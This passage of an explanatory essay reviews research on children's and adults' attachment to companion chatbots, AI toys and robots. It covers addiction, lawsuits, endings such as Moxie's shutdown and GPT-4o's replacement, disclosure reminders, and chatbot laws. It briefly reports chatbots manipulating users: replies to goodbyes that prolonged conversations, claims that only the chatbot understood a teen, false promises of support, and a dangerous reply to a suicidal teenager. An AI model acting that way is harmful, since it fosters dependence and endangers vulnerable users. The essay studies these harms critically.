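Other researchers describe heavy use as addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 334 Reddit posts with the six components psychologists use to describe behavioural addictions, including conflict with work or relationships and relapse after trying to stop. They distinguished people who escape into role-play, people who treat the chatbot as a friend or partner, and people caught in endless rounds of questions and answers. The posts show what such use feels like and that some people cannot easily stop, but not how common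 this is, since people who are happy with how much they use a chatbot rarely post about it.

People caught in rounds of questions have little or no relationship with the chatbot. If compulsive use can arise without one, attachment cannot be the whole explanation. The 28-day trial gives this some support, because among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that these users may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving.

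The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reports that chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis and that researchers often borrow their criteria from gaming, social media and internet use. Borrowed questionnaires can make ordinary use look like illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study that found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users, a share so high that the scale probably also measured habit or liking. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly notes that someone who enjoys a chat and someone who cannot manage distress without one may use a chatbot equally often.

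According to the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, researchers explain emotional dependence on companions mainly through attachment theory, but the available evidence does not establish that this dependence is a clinical disorder. Attachment and addiction are hard to tell apart partly because they predict some of the same things. For example, Fang and colleagues' measure of emotional dependence includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, which an attachment researcher would read as one of the four marks of attachment and an addiction researcher would read as withdrawal.

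Two other observations could distinguish attachment from addiction. An attached person should refuse a substitute, as most children refused the copied bear, whereas someone with a compulsive habit should accept any program that serves the same purpose. Kay has carried Jack over to other AI tools, which suggests that her bond is with the character rather than with one app, though hers is a single case. An attachment that works as a secure base should also leave a person freer to do other things, while an addiction leaves less time for them.

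Some users probably have something close to an attachment, and a few surely have a habit they cannot control. Nobody has yet shown that either is typical of people who use companion chatbots, let alone the far larger number who sometimes tell ChatGPT about their day.

### The court cases

Families have sued AI companies over the deaths of teenagers who had talked with chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* mentions a suit against OpenAI over a boy who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT about it. *How AI Chatbot Companions Create Emotional Dependency* (2026), by the Social Media Victims Law Center, whose lawyers represent families in several such cases, argues that design choices caused harm. Its claims about the cases are allegations until a court has tested them.

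Surviving records of a conversation can show how a chatbot replied to a young person in danger and whether it directed them to help. One dangerous reply is enough to prove that such replies happen. The records cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The fact that a teenager who died had used a chatbot is very weak evidence that it contributed, because 87% of Australian teenagers have used an AI assistant, so most teenagers who die from any cause will have used one too.

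Lawsuits also cannot show how often chatbots do harm, because they leave out teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to call a parent or a helpline. Estimating the overall effect would require comparing young people at similar risk who did and did not confide in a chatbot, including those who came through safely.

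## How these bonds end

A bond with a toy, an invented friend or a chatbot can end in four ways. The child may outgrow the thing, lose it or be let down by it, or its maker may change or withdraw it. A company can silence a talking robot in every home that has one, but it cannot take away a child's blanket or invisible friend. Most of the reassuring evidence about endings comes from children who had already lost interest. It may not apply to children who still want to talk to the robot, whom researchers do not seem to have studied.

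### Outgrowing a blanket

Winnicott thought that over the years a healthy child's transitional object, such as a blanket, goes into what he called limbo: "It is not forgotten and it is not mourned." In his view, the child's feeling for it spreads into play, and later into art and religion, so the child doesn't miss it. The object loses its meaning before the child stops using it.

Angus, an eleven-year-old boy in one of his cases, told him about a purple rabbit with red eyes. Angus said that he had not been fond of it, and that he had given it to Jeremy because it was naughty and fell off the chest of drawers. Then he added, "It still visits me. I like it to visit me." His mother was surprised that he remembered the rabbit. Angus fits the claim in that he had not forgotten the rabbit and did not seem to grieve for it, though he was still somewhat attached to it.

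Surveys give only a rough idea of when children lose these attachments. Attachment to blankets peaked at 18 months in Passman and Halonen's survey, but a falling average across age groups does not show when any one child lost the attachment. Fortuna and colleagues asked mothers of twins, when the twins were about three and again at about five, whether an attachment was current or past. They merged the two answers because they wanted to know which children had ever been attached to an object.

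Many people keep using their comfort objects after childhood. *Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation* cites a report that most children give up their objects as they grow older, but it also reports that over 30% of adolescents and young adults say they use one. Although "use" could mean anything from hugging a bear every night to taking it along to college, this group is too large to treat as an exception.

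Winnicott wrote that the need for a particular object may return at a later age "when deprivation threatens", and he limited his claim about limbo to healthy development. This makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an adult who still needs a bear is deprived or unwell. There is some evidence of a link with illness. *Brain activity to transitional objects in patients with borderline personality disorder* cites hospital studies in which patients who kept stuffed animals or similar things at the bedside were more likely to have a personality disorder. A study outside hospitals found a similar link with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships. But that disorder affects only a few people in a hundred, so it cannot explain why a third of young people still use a comfort object. Some of the hospital studies also counted jewellery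 and photographs, which plenty of healthy people take to hospital.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Winnicott's. Many children let the object go quietly, and a large minority keep it. Nobody has shown that those who let it go grieved, but nobody has followed a group of children closely enough to rule it out.

### How invisible friends leave

Children take up and give up imaginary companions faster than blankets. Adams and colleagues, citing Taylor's 1999 book, write that most companions disappear in childhood, while some last into adolescence and a few into adulthood.

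Taylor and colleagues went back to 12 children with companions after about seven months and found that five no longer played with the same one. Real friendships were hardly more durable at that age, since five of the 14 children who had described a real friend no longer played with that friend. Four children refused to describe their old companion. One seemed not to remember it, and the other three said that theirs had gone. One boy explained that his companion Tompy had been a good friend but was "defective" and had died. He wanted to talk only about his new companion, a small mouse called Gadget, who was in the room.

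Stephanie Carlson, who worked on the follow-up of 100 children, told the University of Washington that children treat imaginary companions much as they treat toys that no longer interest them. Often the companions go away, or the children do not remember. Other children replace them with new companions, or with real friends who meet some of the same needs.

Adults who remember their companions tell more dramatic stories. For *Imaginary Companionship and Adult Memory Narratives*, Rond (2016) interviewed nine students at Oxford Brookes University. One said that a car had run over her friend Minnie. Another recalled that Carlene and Ping Ling disappeared after she opened the letter box one day, and that she told her mother they had moved to a bigger house because there were too many of them. A third student's companion was an old lady called Mrs Barlow, who resembled a grandmother the girl rarely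 saw. Mrs Barlow came less often once the girl's younger brother had learned to talk and the girl had somebody else to play with. A fourth said that some of his characters lasted a week and others a year, and that he planned to put one or two of them in a book.

Grief hardly appears in these accounts. Minnie's creator said the death was "maybe a little bit sad", and that she could not think why she had imagined it. Rond also describes a 2008 study by Kastenbaum and Fox, in which eight of 36 people said their companion had died. Others remembered their companion gradually fading and recalled no regret. They said that changes in the family, for example, had made them less lonely and drawn them towards other people.

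Memories of early childhood are weak evidence, and some of Rond's students could not separate what they remembered from what their mothers had told them. Many children also forget their companions, sometimes within two years of outgrowing them, as Taylor told Science Friday. Her daughter Amber does not remember Michael Rose, though Taylor does. Adults who still remember a companion are probably those to whom it mattered most, so if children often grieved for long, they should be the ones to report it. But a four-year-old could cry for three days over an invisible friend and remember nothing of it at twenty. The accounts are therefore evidence against lasting grief, but they don't show how children felt at the time.

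Even the violent endings were the children's own inventions. Minnie's creator imagined the car accident herself, though she may not have felt that she chose it, just as other children feel that they can't control their companions. Adults have little power to end these bonds. One of Rond's students had a strict father who let her know through her mother that he disapproved of her imaginary friend. He could not have taken the friend away, but thinking about his disapproval still gives her "not a very nice feeling".

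### Breaking up with a television character

Researchers call the end of a parasocial relationship a parasocial breakup. Bond and Calvert (2014) surveyed parents of children aged two to eight about such breakups. The parents most often said this was because the child had grown up, taken to other characters or got used to the old one.

Aguiar, Richards and colleagues (2019) questioned 138 parents of preschool and school-age children for *Children's Parasocial Breakups With Media Characters From the Perspective of the Parent*. According to the parents, 51% of the children had been through a breakup with a favourite character, after a relationship of about two years. The children's new favourites taught fewer academic lessons than the old ones, which would fit a move away from programmes for preschoolers.

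In both surveys the child usually ends the bond, although a parent can also end it by banning a programme. Both relied on parents' reports, and parents will notice that a child has stopped asking for a character but may not know whether the child misses it. Still, a child who gets bored with a character has little to grieve.

People react differently when the broadcaster ends the relationship. *When TV neighbours become good friends*, a study of fans of the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* after the series finished, reports earlier findings that fans show something like grief when a favourite character dies. Most of that research analysed social media posts, such as those about deaths in *Game of Thrones* and *Grey's Anatomy*. The people who write such posts are the ones who were upset, so the posts cannot show how common the feeling is. Still, some viewers grieved for characters they knew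 were fictional.

### Lost and replaced toys

A lost bear differs from an outgrown one because the child still wants it. The evidence on how children react to the loss is indirect. Most children who put a bedtime object through the copying machine insisted on getting the original back, so an identical replacement bear is unlikely to work for long. Some children accept a substitute, as Winnicott's Y did.

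The first few nights after a child loses a blanket or bear are likely to be the worst. A child who needs it to fall asleep has lost a way of calming down as well as a companion. The playroom experiments suggest that the mother's presence makes up for much of this, but the child will still ask for the one that was lost.

A lost toy may also leave the child waiting. Grief researchers use the term "ambiguous loss" when someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone, such as a missing person. A bear left on a train fits this description, because it still exists somewhere and might turn up. A child who doesn't know where the bear is can make up what it is doing. Angus did something similar with the rabbit that visited him, although he had given his own rabbit away rather than lost it.

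### When the thing itself disappoints

A child can also give something up because it failed. Angus said that his rabbit was naughty, and Tompy was defective. With an ordinary toy or an invented friend, the child makes up the fault, and might have done so after losing interest for some other reason.

An AI toy has faults of its own, and the children in the Washington study turned against toys that didn't listen. This ending is probably the least painful, because the disappointment comes before much of a bond has formed. Habituation, one of the reasons parents gave for breakups with television characters, works similarly but more slowly.

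A chatbot can disappoint someone who is already attached to it. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied about 800 Reddit posts on endings with AI companions. In some posts, the companion seemed to break off the relationship. "I'm heartbroken after this conversation. I guess it's over," one user wrote. An imaginary companion can misbehave or leave too, but the child can bring it back the next day and give it a better character. A chatbot's user can start a new conversation but may get the same answer.

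### When the maker withdraws it

Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, told customers in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie cost $799 and was meant for children aged 5 to 10, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). It first took children through "missions" that helped child and robot get to know each other, then told jokes, played games and chatted with them about their interests and emotions.

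Embodied told families in its *Closing FAQs* that an investor had pulled out at the last minute and that Moxie would probably stop working within days, though it did not know the exact date. None of the robot's interactive features would work without the company's online service, and Embodied could not offer refunds or keep staff to answer questions. It included a letter to help parents explain the closure in a way suited to their child's age. It also said that it was looking for a new home for Moxie and would tell families if it found one, but could promise nothing. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice.

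Parents therefore had to tell their children that a friend would soon go silent, that nobody knew on which day, and that it might come back. Several videos that owners posted online show children crying as their parents explain this, according to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*. The videos cannot show how many children were upset, because parents are unlikely to post one of a child who did not mind. They also do not show how the children felt a month later.

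Marion Kern, an expert quoted in heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, was most worried about autistic children. She said they often see robots as friends, find any break in habit very stressful, and would not be helped by a different robot. This is a professional opinion about what might happen, not a finding from children who lost a Moxie. It fits the evidence that children refuse substitutes for a loved object, but the copying-machine experiment used soft toys and blankets and did not single out autistic children.

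Other companies have changed or withdrawn companions used mostly or partly by adults:

| What the company did | What users still had |
|---|---|
| Replika removed erotic role-play, February 2023 | The same companion, which many found cold |
| Soulmate shut down, later in 2023 | Their memories, and any records they had saved |
| OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users, August 2025 | ChatGPT with a different manner, until GPT-4o returned within days |
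| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, late 2025 | The app without the conversations |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes studies of people who used the companion apps Replika and Soulmate. Some Replika users took a change to the app as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. When Soulmate closed, users described what had happened as deletion, departure or death. Those who saw their companion as a character that could move tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users held digital funerals.

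Lai's own study concerns GPT-4o, the model the 981 adults in the 28-day trial had used. It covers 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 381 accounts on X over nine days. Two researchers read every post and agreed closely on how to classify it. About 27% of the posts expressed a bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. One user wrote, "4o was my safe haven", and a safe haven is one of the four marks of attachment. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

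Nearly three-fifths of the posts fitted none of the study's categories, so grief was only part of the protest. Users were also angry that they had had no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest over users' rights, but warns that the study can show only an association. People on X also write for an audience, and protesters have reason to use strong language.

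Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts from five Reddit forums for users of AI companions and chatbots. In a random sample of 500 posts, one in ten was about an ending. The researchers then used a language model to pick out about 86,500 such posts from 308,000, and read about 800 of these in six rounds, stopping when further posts added nothing new. They found that many users distinguish the companion from the company that runs it. These users speak of a companion who used to live on one service and now lives on another, or accuse the company of tearing a companion apart.

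People who gave the companion a name and called it "he" or "she" tended to express more intense grief than those who treated it as a service. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers judged both the grief and the view of the companion from the same words, and someone who writes dramatically will score high on both. The researchers looked for exceptions, such as users who grieved intensely for an "it", but none of the seven common patterns they describe is an exception of this kind.

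Their most useful finding for parents is that users who believed they could get the companion back kept trying, by feeding old conversations into the new version or rebuilding the character elsewhere. One described the result as a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on to something else. Here too the posts can't show cause and effect, since people who can't let go may persuade themselves that there is still a chance. But if hope does prolong the distress, telling a seven-year-old that Moxie might return, though kind, may prolong the child's distress too.

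Character.AI's ban is the case closest to children, because it applied only to users under 18. The company imposed it after a fourteen-year-old who had talked intensively with one of its chatbots died by suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban a much-needed measure, but report that several Reddit users described it as "absolute hell". Their posts do not show their ages, so some may have been adults whom the company's age checks had wrongly flagged as minors. Research on grief for AI companions has so far dealt with adults or people of unknown age, and nobody seems to have studied it in children or younger teenagers.

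### When the ending is not the child's own act

Children seem to part from invisible friends without much grief, but this may have more to do with timing than with the kind of friend. A child who outgrows an invisible friend stops caring first and stops playing afterwards, so the endings in those studies came when the child had little left to lose. An AI friend can be withdrawn at any time, including when the child is most attached to it, so losing one may be harder. Nobody knows how a four-year-old would react if an invisible friend could vanish against the child's wishes.

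How much the end of a bond hurts probably depends less on who ended it than on whether the person still cares. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who had played a prince protected by a female knight in a chat app. He uninstalled the app because it was taking up too much of his life, and wrote, "Now I feel empty," though he knew that she was "just lines of code". They report that users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, but many of those users may have cared less to begin with. Some people in the study who chose to leave still cared a great deal, and they wrote with as much distress as people whose companions a company had changed.

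Having no say in the ending may still upset people, even when they haven't lost a companion. People who relied on GPT-4o for work were angry too, though they had no friend to mourn. A child would have another reason to object if the machine seemed to suffer, as Robovie did at the closet door, and might worry about what the closure is like for Moxie.

The child also has to make sense of the robot's silence. Tompy's creator had a complete story in which his friend was defective and then died. With Moxie, the story has to come from a parent or a company's letter, while the robot still stands on the shelf. Children have explained a chatbot's silence in human terms before, so a five-year-old might easily conclude that Moxie is asleep and keep trying to wake it, as some adults kept trying to revive their companions.

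Young children may also be able to cope with a companion's shutdown in a way that adults can't, because they are good at supplying a toy's side of the conversation. Children in the AIBO study were as affectionate with a silent stuffed dog as with the robot. A Moxie that no longer talks could become an ordinary personified object, with the child providing its voice. Science Friday reports that in 2015 Taylor and her student Naomi Aguiar found that children were entertained by a virtual dog but felt protection and friendship from a stuffed one. If children value a toy's body more than its replies, losing the replies may hurt them less than adults expect. Providing the voice should work better for a five-year-old than for a ten-year-old who liked Moxie because it answered questions, and it should work least well for a teenager whose companion was only text on a screen.

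Researchers could test much of this the next time a robot company closes. They would need to find families quickly and record how often each child had been playing with the robot before the news. If timing is what matters, children who had already put it away should barely notice, and those who talked to it every day should be upset for longer than children who lose a favourite soft toy. Researchers could also compare 17-year-olds, who lost their conversations under Character.AI's rule, with 18-year-olds, who kept theirs and are otherwise nearly the same. A survey of both groups, allowing for those who had lied about their age, could show whether the ban left teenagers lonelier, and for how long.

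## Whether reminders, design changes and laws weaken the bond

People can become attached to things they know are not alive. The man who felt empty after uninstalling his chat app knew that his knight was "just lines of code", and most children with invisible friends know that they made them up. Lawmakers often favour making chatbots tell users that they are machines, but these reminders may not prevent attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, notes that memory, personalisation and repeated contact can create attachment even in users who understand that the system is artificial.

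Telling people might still weaken a bond, even if it does not prevent one. To find out, researchers have to inform some users and not others, then compare the two groups.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues in Amsterdam tested reminders with a robot. They had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spend about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. For half of the children, the adult explained what robots lack or pointed out that Nao's story was already in its computer. The other half heard unrelated remarks, for example that fairy tales often feature dragons. Nao said the same things to all the children and never claimed to have human abilities.

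The children who heard about the robot's limits thought it less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves, and they trusted it less. But they felt just as close to it as the other children did.

Earlier experiments had found even smaller effects. Children who had watched someone program a robot still said that it had feelings and free will, and introducing a robot as a machine rather than a friend made no difference. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that these studies mostly taught children how a robot works, and a child can accept that people build and control a robot while still believing that it has a mind. Telling the child that the robot has no feelings contradicts that belief directly.

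*Transparent robots* (2023) reports a later experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, in which the robot itself gave the information. This time closeness fell as well as trust, apparently because the children saw the robot as less human-like. Perhaps children take such news more seriously from the robot than from an adult, or perhaps the larger sample revealed an effect that was missed in the earlier one. In *The wizard and I* (2022), children who were told that a person was operating the robot saw it as less autonomous and less human-like, but felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much.

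These meetings were all short, usually with a robot the child did not know. They suggest that candour can slow the start of a bond. A child who has talked to the same toy every night for a year may react differently, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### A warm chatbot and a candid one

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared two ways a chatbot might talk to adolescents. In an online experiment, 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each read two short conversations in random order. In both, a pupil complains that classmates ignored his or her ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the pupil to raise it with them. The "relational" chatbot replies, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The "transparent" one says that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talks about what many students feel and what research shows.

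Among the 253 adolescents who liked at least one of the chatbots and could choose, 67% preferred the relational one, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 did not want to talk to either. Parents leaned the same way but less strongly, with 53% choosing the relational chatbot for their child and 29% the transparent one. The adolescents also rated both chatbots from 1 to 5:

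| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a chatbot can be candid without becoming less useful. The ratings only weakly support this. The difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust, but only the difference in trust was statistically significant, probably because the analysis adjusted the two ratings for different things. The adolescents may well have found the warm chatbot somewhat more helpful too.

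The two chatbots also differed in tone, and some adolescents may have disliked the transparent one because it sounded like a leaflet. The experiment didn't include a friendly chatbot that also said it had no feelings, so it can't show how much of the difference in ratings came from the reminder. The participants only read somebody else's conversation, so their ratings are first impressions and weak evidence about attachment.

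The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and worse friendships than those who liked both. The paper calls them socially and emotionally vulnerable, but their average anxiety score was 51.3, against a reference population average of 50. The roughly 35 adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were the unusual group, with a lower than average anxiety score of 44.9. Preferring a warm chatbot is therefore not a warning sign in itself, although the pattern fits the finding that lonely people see more humanity in machines.

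### The dispute over reminders

Nomisha Kurian, who studies how AI affects children, recommends reminders in Internet Matters' guide for parents, *How to decide if an AI tool is safe and helpful*. She writes that a safe tool should tell children that it is a computer and not a human friend, and repeat this occasionally, because it helps reduce confusion and over-attachment. She also advises parents to try the chatbot first and be wary if it says it feels sad or promises to keep secrets.

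Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that mandatory reminders may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper, which a psychology journal published in February 2026. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a person. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or turn the whole school against them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it is meant to weaken. It could also make someone who feels supported only by a chatbot feel even more alone. The researchers fear that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts, though their evidence for that is one young person's last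 message.

Studies of people in relationships with chatbots leave out anyone who was put off by knowing that a chatbot isn't human, which weakens the researchers' first point. Reminders could plausibly encourage confiding, but the robot experiments suggest the opposite, since children who heard about the robot's limits trusted it less. No experiment has tested whether reminders distress lonely users. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

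Much of the disagreement comes from considering different users. Kurian writes about children who may not know what a chatbot is, and a four-year-old can't work this out the way they can with an invented friend. Laestadius is mainly concerned with people who knowingly sought out a chatbot for company. A reminder seems most useful to a young child who has just started using a chatbot, and least useful to a lonely sixteen-year-old who has been using one for months. Laestadius wants researchers to work out when reminders should pause, but under a rule that requires one every few hours, they would appear regardless of what the user has just said.

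### Changing what the chatbot does

Designers could also make the chatbot seem less like a person, but changing how it looks probably won't achieve much. In ten of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children attributed human qualities to the program even when its character was openly non-human, such as a penguin, a cartoon cat or a friendly tree. The character's coherent responses seemed to be what mattered. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that over-attachment does not depend only on obvious cues such as a human voice, and cites a study in which users who found a companion more personalised were also more attached to it.

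Changing what the chatbot says is a better approach. The largest difference in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment was in emotional closeness, so a chatbot that stops saying "I care" would probably feel less close. It need not be as cold as Gabbo, the toy that answered "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. It could thank the child and ask who else they love.

Some chatbot claims should be removed because they are false, whether or not removing them weakens the bond. The relational chatbot in the experiment promised to support the pupil "no matter what happens", but no company can guarantee that. For example, families who owned the Moxie robot had only days' warning that it would probably stop talking. Some young Australian users reported that a chatbot told them only it understood them, which a chatbot cannot know.

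The change with the best evidence is removing manipulative replies to goodbyes. These replies kept users of companion apps talking for longer, so conversations should be shorter without them. Removing them would not necessarily loosen the attachment, but it would let people leave when they want to.

Limits on a chatbot's memory are harder to judge. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which studies technology for the state's legislature, suggests in its *Supplementary Report* (2026) that accounts for minors should by default keep no data from one chat to the next. That would protect privacy and probably make attachment less likely. But if a company made this change for a child who was already attached, the child might feel that the friend had forgotten everything, much as some Replika users felt that an update had killed their companion.

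A toy that hears "I'm sad" could suggest telling a parent, which would address Emily Goodacre's worry that children will confide in a toy and get comfort from nobody. Researchers do not seem to have tested this with children, though the adults who warmed to human listeners after talking to a stranger provide indirect support. But if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that people confide in chatbots because chatbots don't tell anyone, a teenager who knows that the program may alert a parent could say less.

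The study of Fluffo, the animated panda, suggests that having a parent present may help some children make sense of a chatbot. But Kim and colleagues had a researcher check each of Fluffo's replies before the child heard it, so no parent had to explain a reply like Gabbo's. A parent's presence did not seem to put children off the chatbot, though it may change what they think it is.

**Planning the ending.** Nobody has compared planned and sudden endings to a companion service. The adults who accepted that their companion was gone for good seemed to move on more easily than those who kept trying to bring it back. If children are similar, a company that closes a service should give a fixed date, say plainly that the voice will not return, and leave the child a physical toy to play with. This would cost little, but a company about to close may have no staff left to do it.

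### Standards for toys

The Cambridge researchers who filmed children with Gabbo want regulators to set standards for AI toys and give safe ones a kitemark, a British quality label. They also want limits on how far a toy may encourage children to befriend it or confide in it, clearer privacy policies, and tighter control over other companies' access to the AI models. They say manufacturers should test toys with children and consult child-protection specialists before release. They advise parents to keep such toys in shared family spaces, according to the University of Cambridge. In their survey, 69% of early-years practitioners said their sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children.

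The proposal to test toys with children has the best support. Fourteen children were enough to show that Gabbo mishandled affection, sadness and pretend play, so its manufacturer could have found this out before selling it. The proposal to limit how strongly toys encourage friendship rests on concern about possible harm, since nobody has followed children with AI toys long enough to measure it. Such a limit would also be hard to certify, because no test shows how strongly a toy encourages friendship. An inspector could more easily check whether a toy says particular things, such as that it loves the child, will keep a secret or will be sad if the child leaves.

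George Looker runs Babyzone, the charity that helped with the study. He would go further and let companies market these toys to parents only where there is robust evidence. A strict version of this rule would keep every current AI toy off the market. It might also slow the gathering of that evidence, unless companies could lend toys to families for research.

### American law

California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. Its main rule, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, is that a company must clearly tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The company also needs a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, a company that knows a user is a minor must also tell the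 user that they are talking to AI, take reasonable steps to prevent sexual material and, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

The three-hour reminder would seldom appear. In the 28-day trial with ChatGPT, the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day. Devoted users of companion apps talk for longer than people in a trial, but even a teenager who talks to a companion for an hour every night might never see the reminder. The law also applies these duties only to users whom the company knows to be minors. The robot experiments give some support to the initial disclosure. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services from July 2027. These reports may help to show how well companies deal with emergencies, but not whether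 users become less dependent.

On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a much stronger law, Senate Bill 1119 ("Adam's Law"), which amends the earlier one. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe it as the only American law that requires chatbot companies to assess the risks to child users in detail and undergo independent child safety audits. It also requires age verification and sets default limits on how long a child can chat. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

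A time limit affects everyone who would otherwise exceed it, but it is unclear whether it weakens dependence. The 28-day trial found a link between long use and dependence, which does not show that a cap would have helped. The audits could be the most valuable part of the law if researchers can see the results.

JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Most resemble California's 2025 law, requiring regular disclosures, crisis procedures and stricter protection for minors. Many exempt smart speakers and video game characters. Congress had passed none of the main federal bills by August, though the House had approved one. None of them, as JCOTS describes them, singles out talking toys.

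| Federal bill | Main provisions on chatbots | Whether the evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans minors from AI companions and requires age verification | Hardly. Nobody has measured how minors fare after losing access |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Tells minors that the chatbot is not human, reminds them to take a break after three hours, orders a four-year study of minors' mental health and blocks state laws on the same matters | Some support for disclosure. The study would supply evidence that is now missing |
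| KIDS Act (passed by the House) | Similar disclosure and break reminders, plus crisis resources for minors | As above |
| CHATBOT Act | Bans advertising that implies a professional licence | Concerns misplaced trust more than attachment |

JCOTS admits that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It recommends legislation anyway because it thinks governments waited too long to regulate social media and companies' voluntary promises did not work. Its options for Virginia include a label that stays visible throughout a conversation and a break reminder every two hours for users of all ages. By default, chatbots would also avoid the style most adolescents preferred, with its personal pronouns and simulated empathy. Users with an account could switch to a warmer version, but minors could not do so by default. JCOTS also proposes reviewing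 the law after a year, which is sensible because the remedies are untried.

### China, the European Union and Britain

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like interactive AI in December 2025. The draft would have made companies look for signs of emotional dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. These rules address the bond more directly than California's 2025 law does. But to look for dependence, a company has to analyse intimate conversations, and the existing questionnaires can score ordinary liking as dependence.

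The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to ensure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a toy that uses guilt to keep a child playing, but a regulator would have to show the harm, and the research on AI toys cannot yet do so. A separate EU toy safety regulation, adopted in 2025, requires manufacturers to consider children's mental health, but it applies only from 2030.

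Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts. It was not designed for private conversations between a child and a soft toy, which is one reason the Cambridge proposals for toy standards matter in Britain.

### What the rules could cost

Making a chatbot less comforting takes comfort away from some of its users. The adolescents most drawn to the warm chatbot tended to have worse relationships at home, and some may have few other people to talk to. More than half of the parents in the same experiment preferred the warm style for their own child. Adults let toddlers keep their blankets even though a blanket cannot love a child back. But a company can use a child's attachment to a chatbot to sell something or to prolong a conversation, which is a reason to regulate what companies do with the bond more strictly than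 the bond itself.

Rules for minors also require companies to know which users are minors. JCOTS warns that age verification may lead companies to collect more data on children, and that many state bills do not say how companies should verify age. The checks can also be wrong, and an adult whom Character.AI's system mistook for a minor would have lost open-ended conversations, as teenagers did. American courts may also have to decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output or a user's right to receive it.

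Teenagers may also have good reasons for their choices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed California's new restrictions on social media for under-16s partly because they would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". That objection would also apply with some force to a complete ban on AI companions for under-18s, like the one in the GUARD Act. In the Australian survey, sexually diverse teenagers used companion apps far more than their straight peers, and some may be asking a chatbot questions they do not yet dare to ask at home. Automatic alerts to parents could endanger these teenagers if the alerts covered more than threats of self-harm.

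Minors differ widely in how well they understand these machines. A seventeen-year-old may know more about language models than legislators do, while a five-year-old may think a toy is asleep. JCOTS suggests strict default settings that parents can loosen as a child grows up, and it wants lawmakers to consult young people on draft rules. This approach handles differences in age better than a single ban, but it leaves the decision to parents, many of whom do not know that their child uses a companion app.
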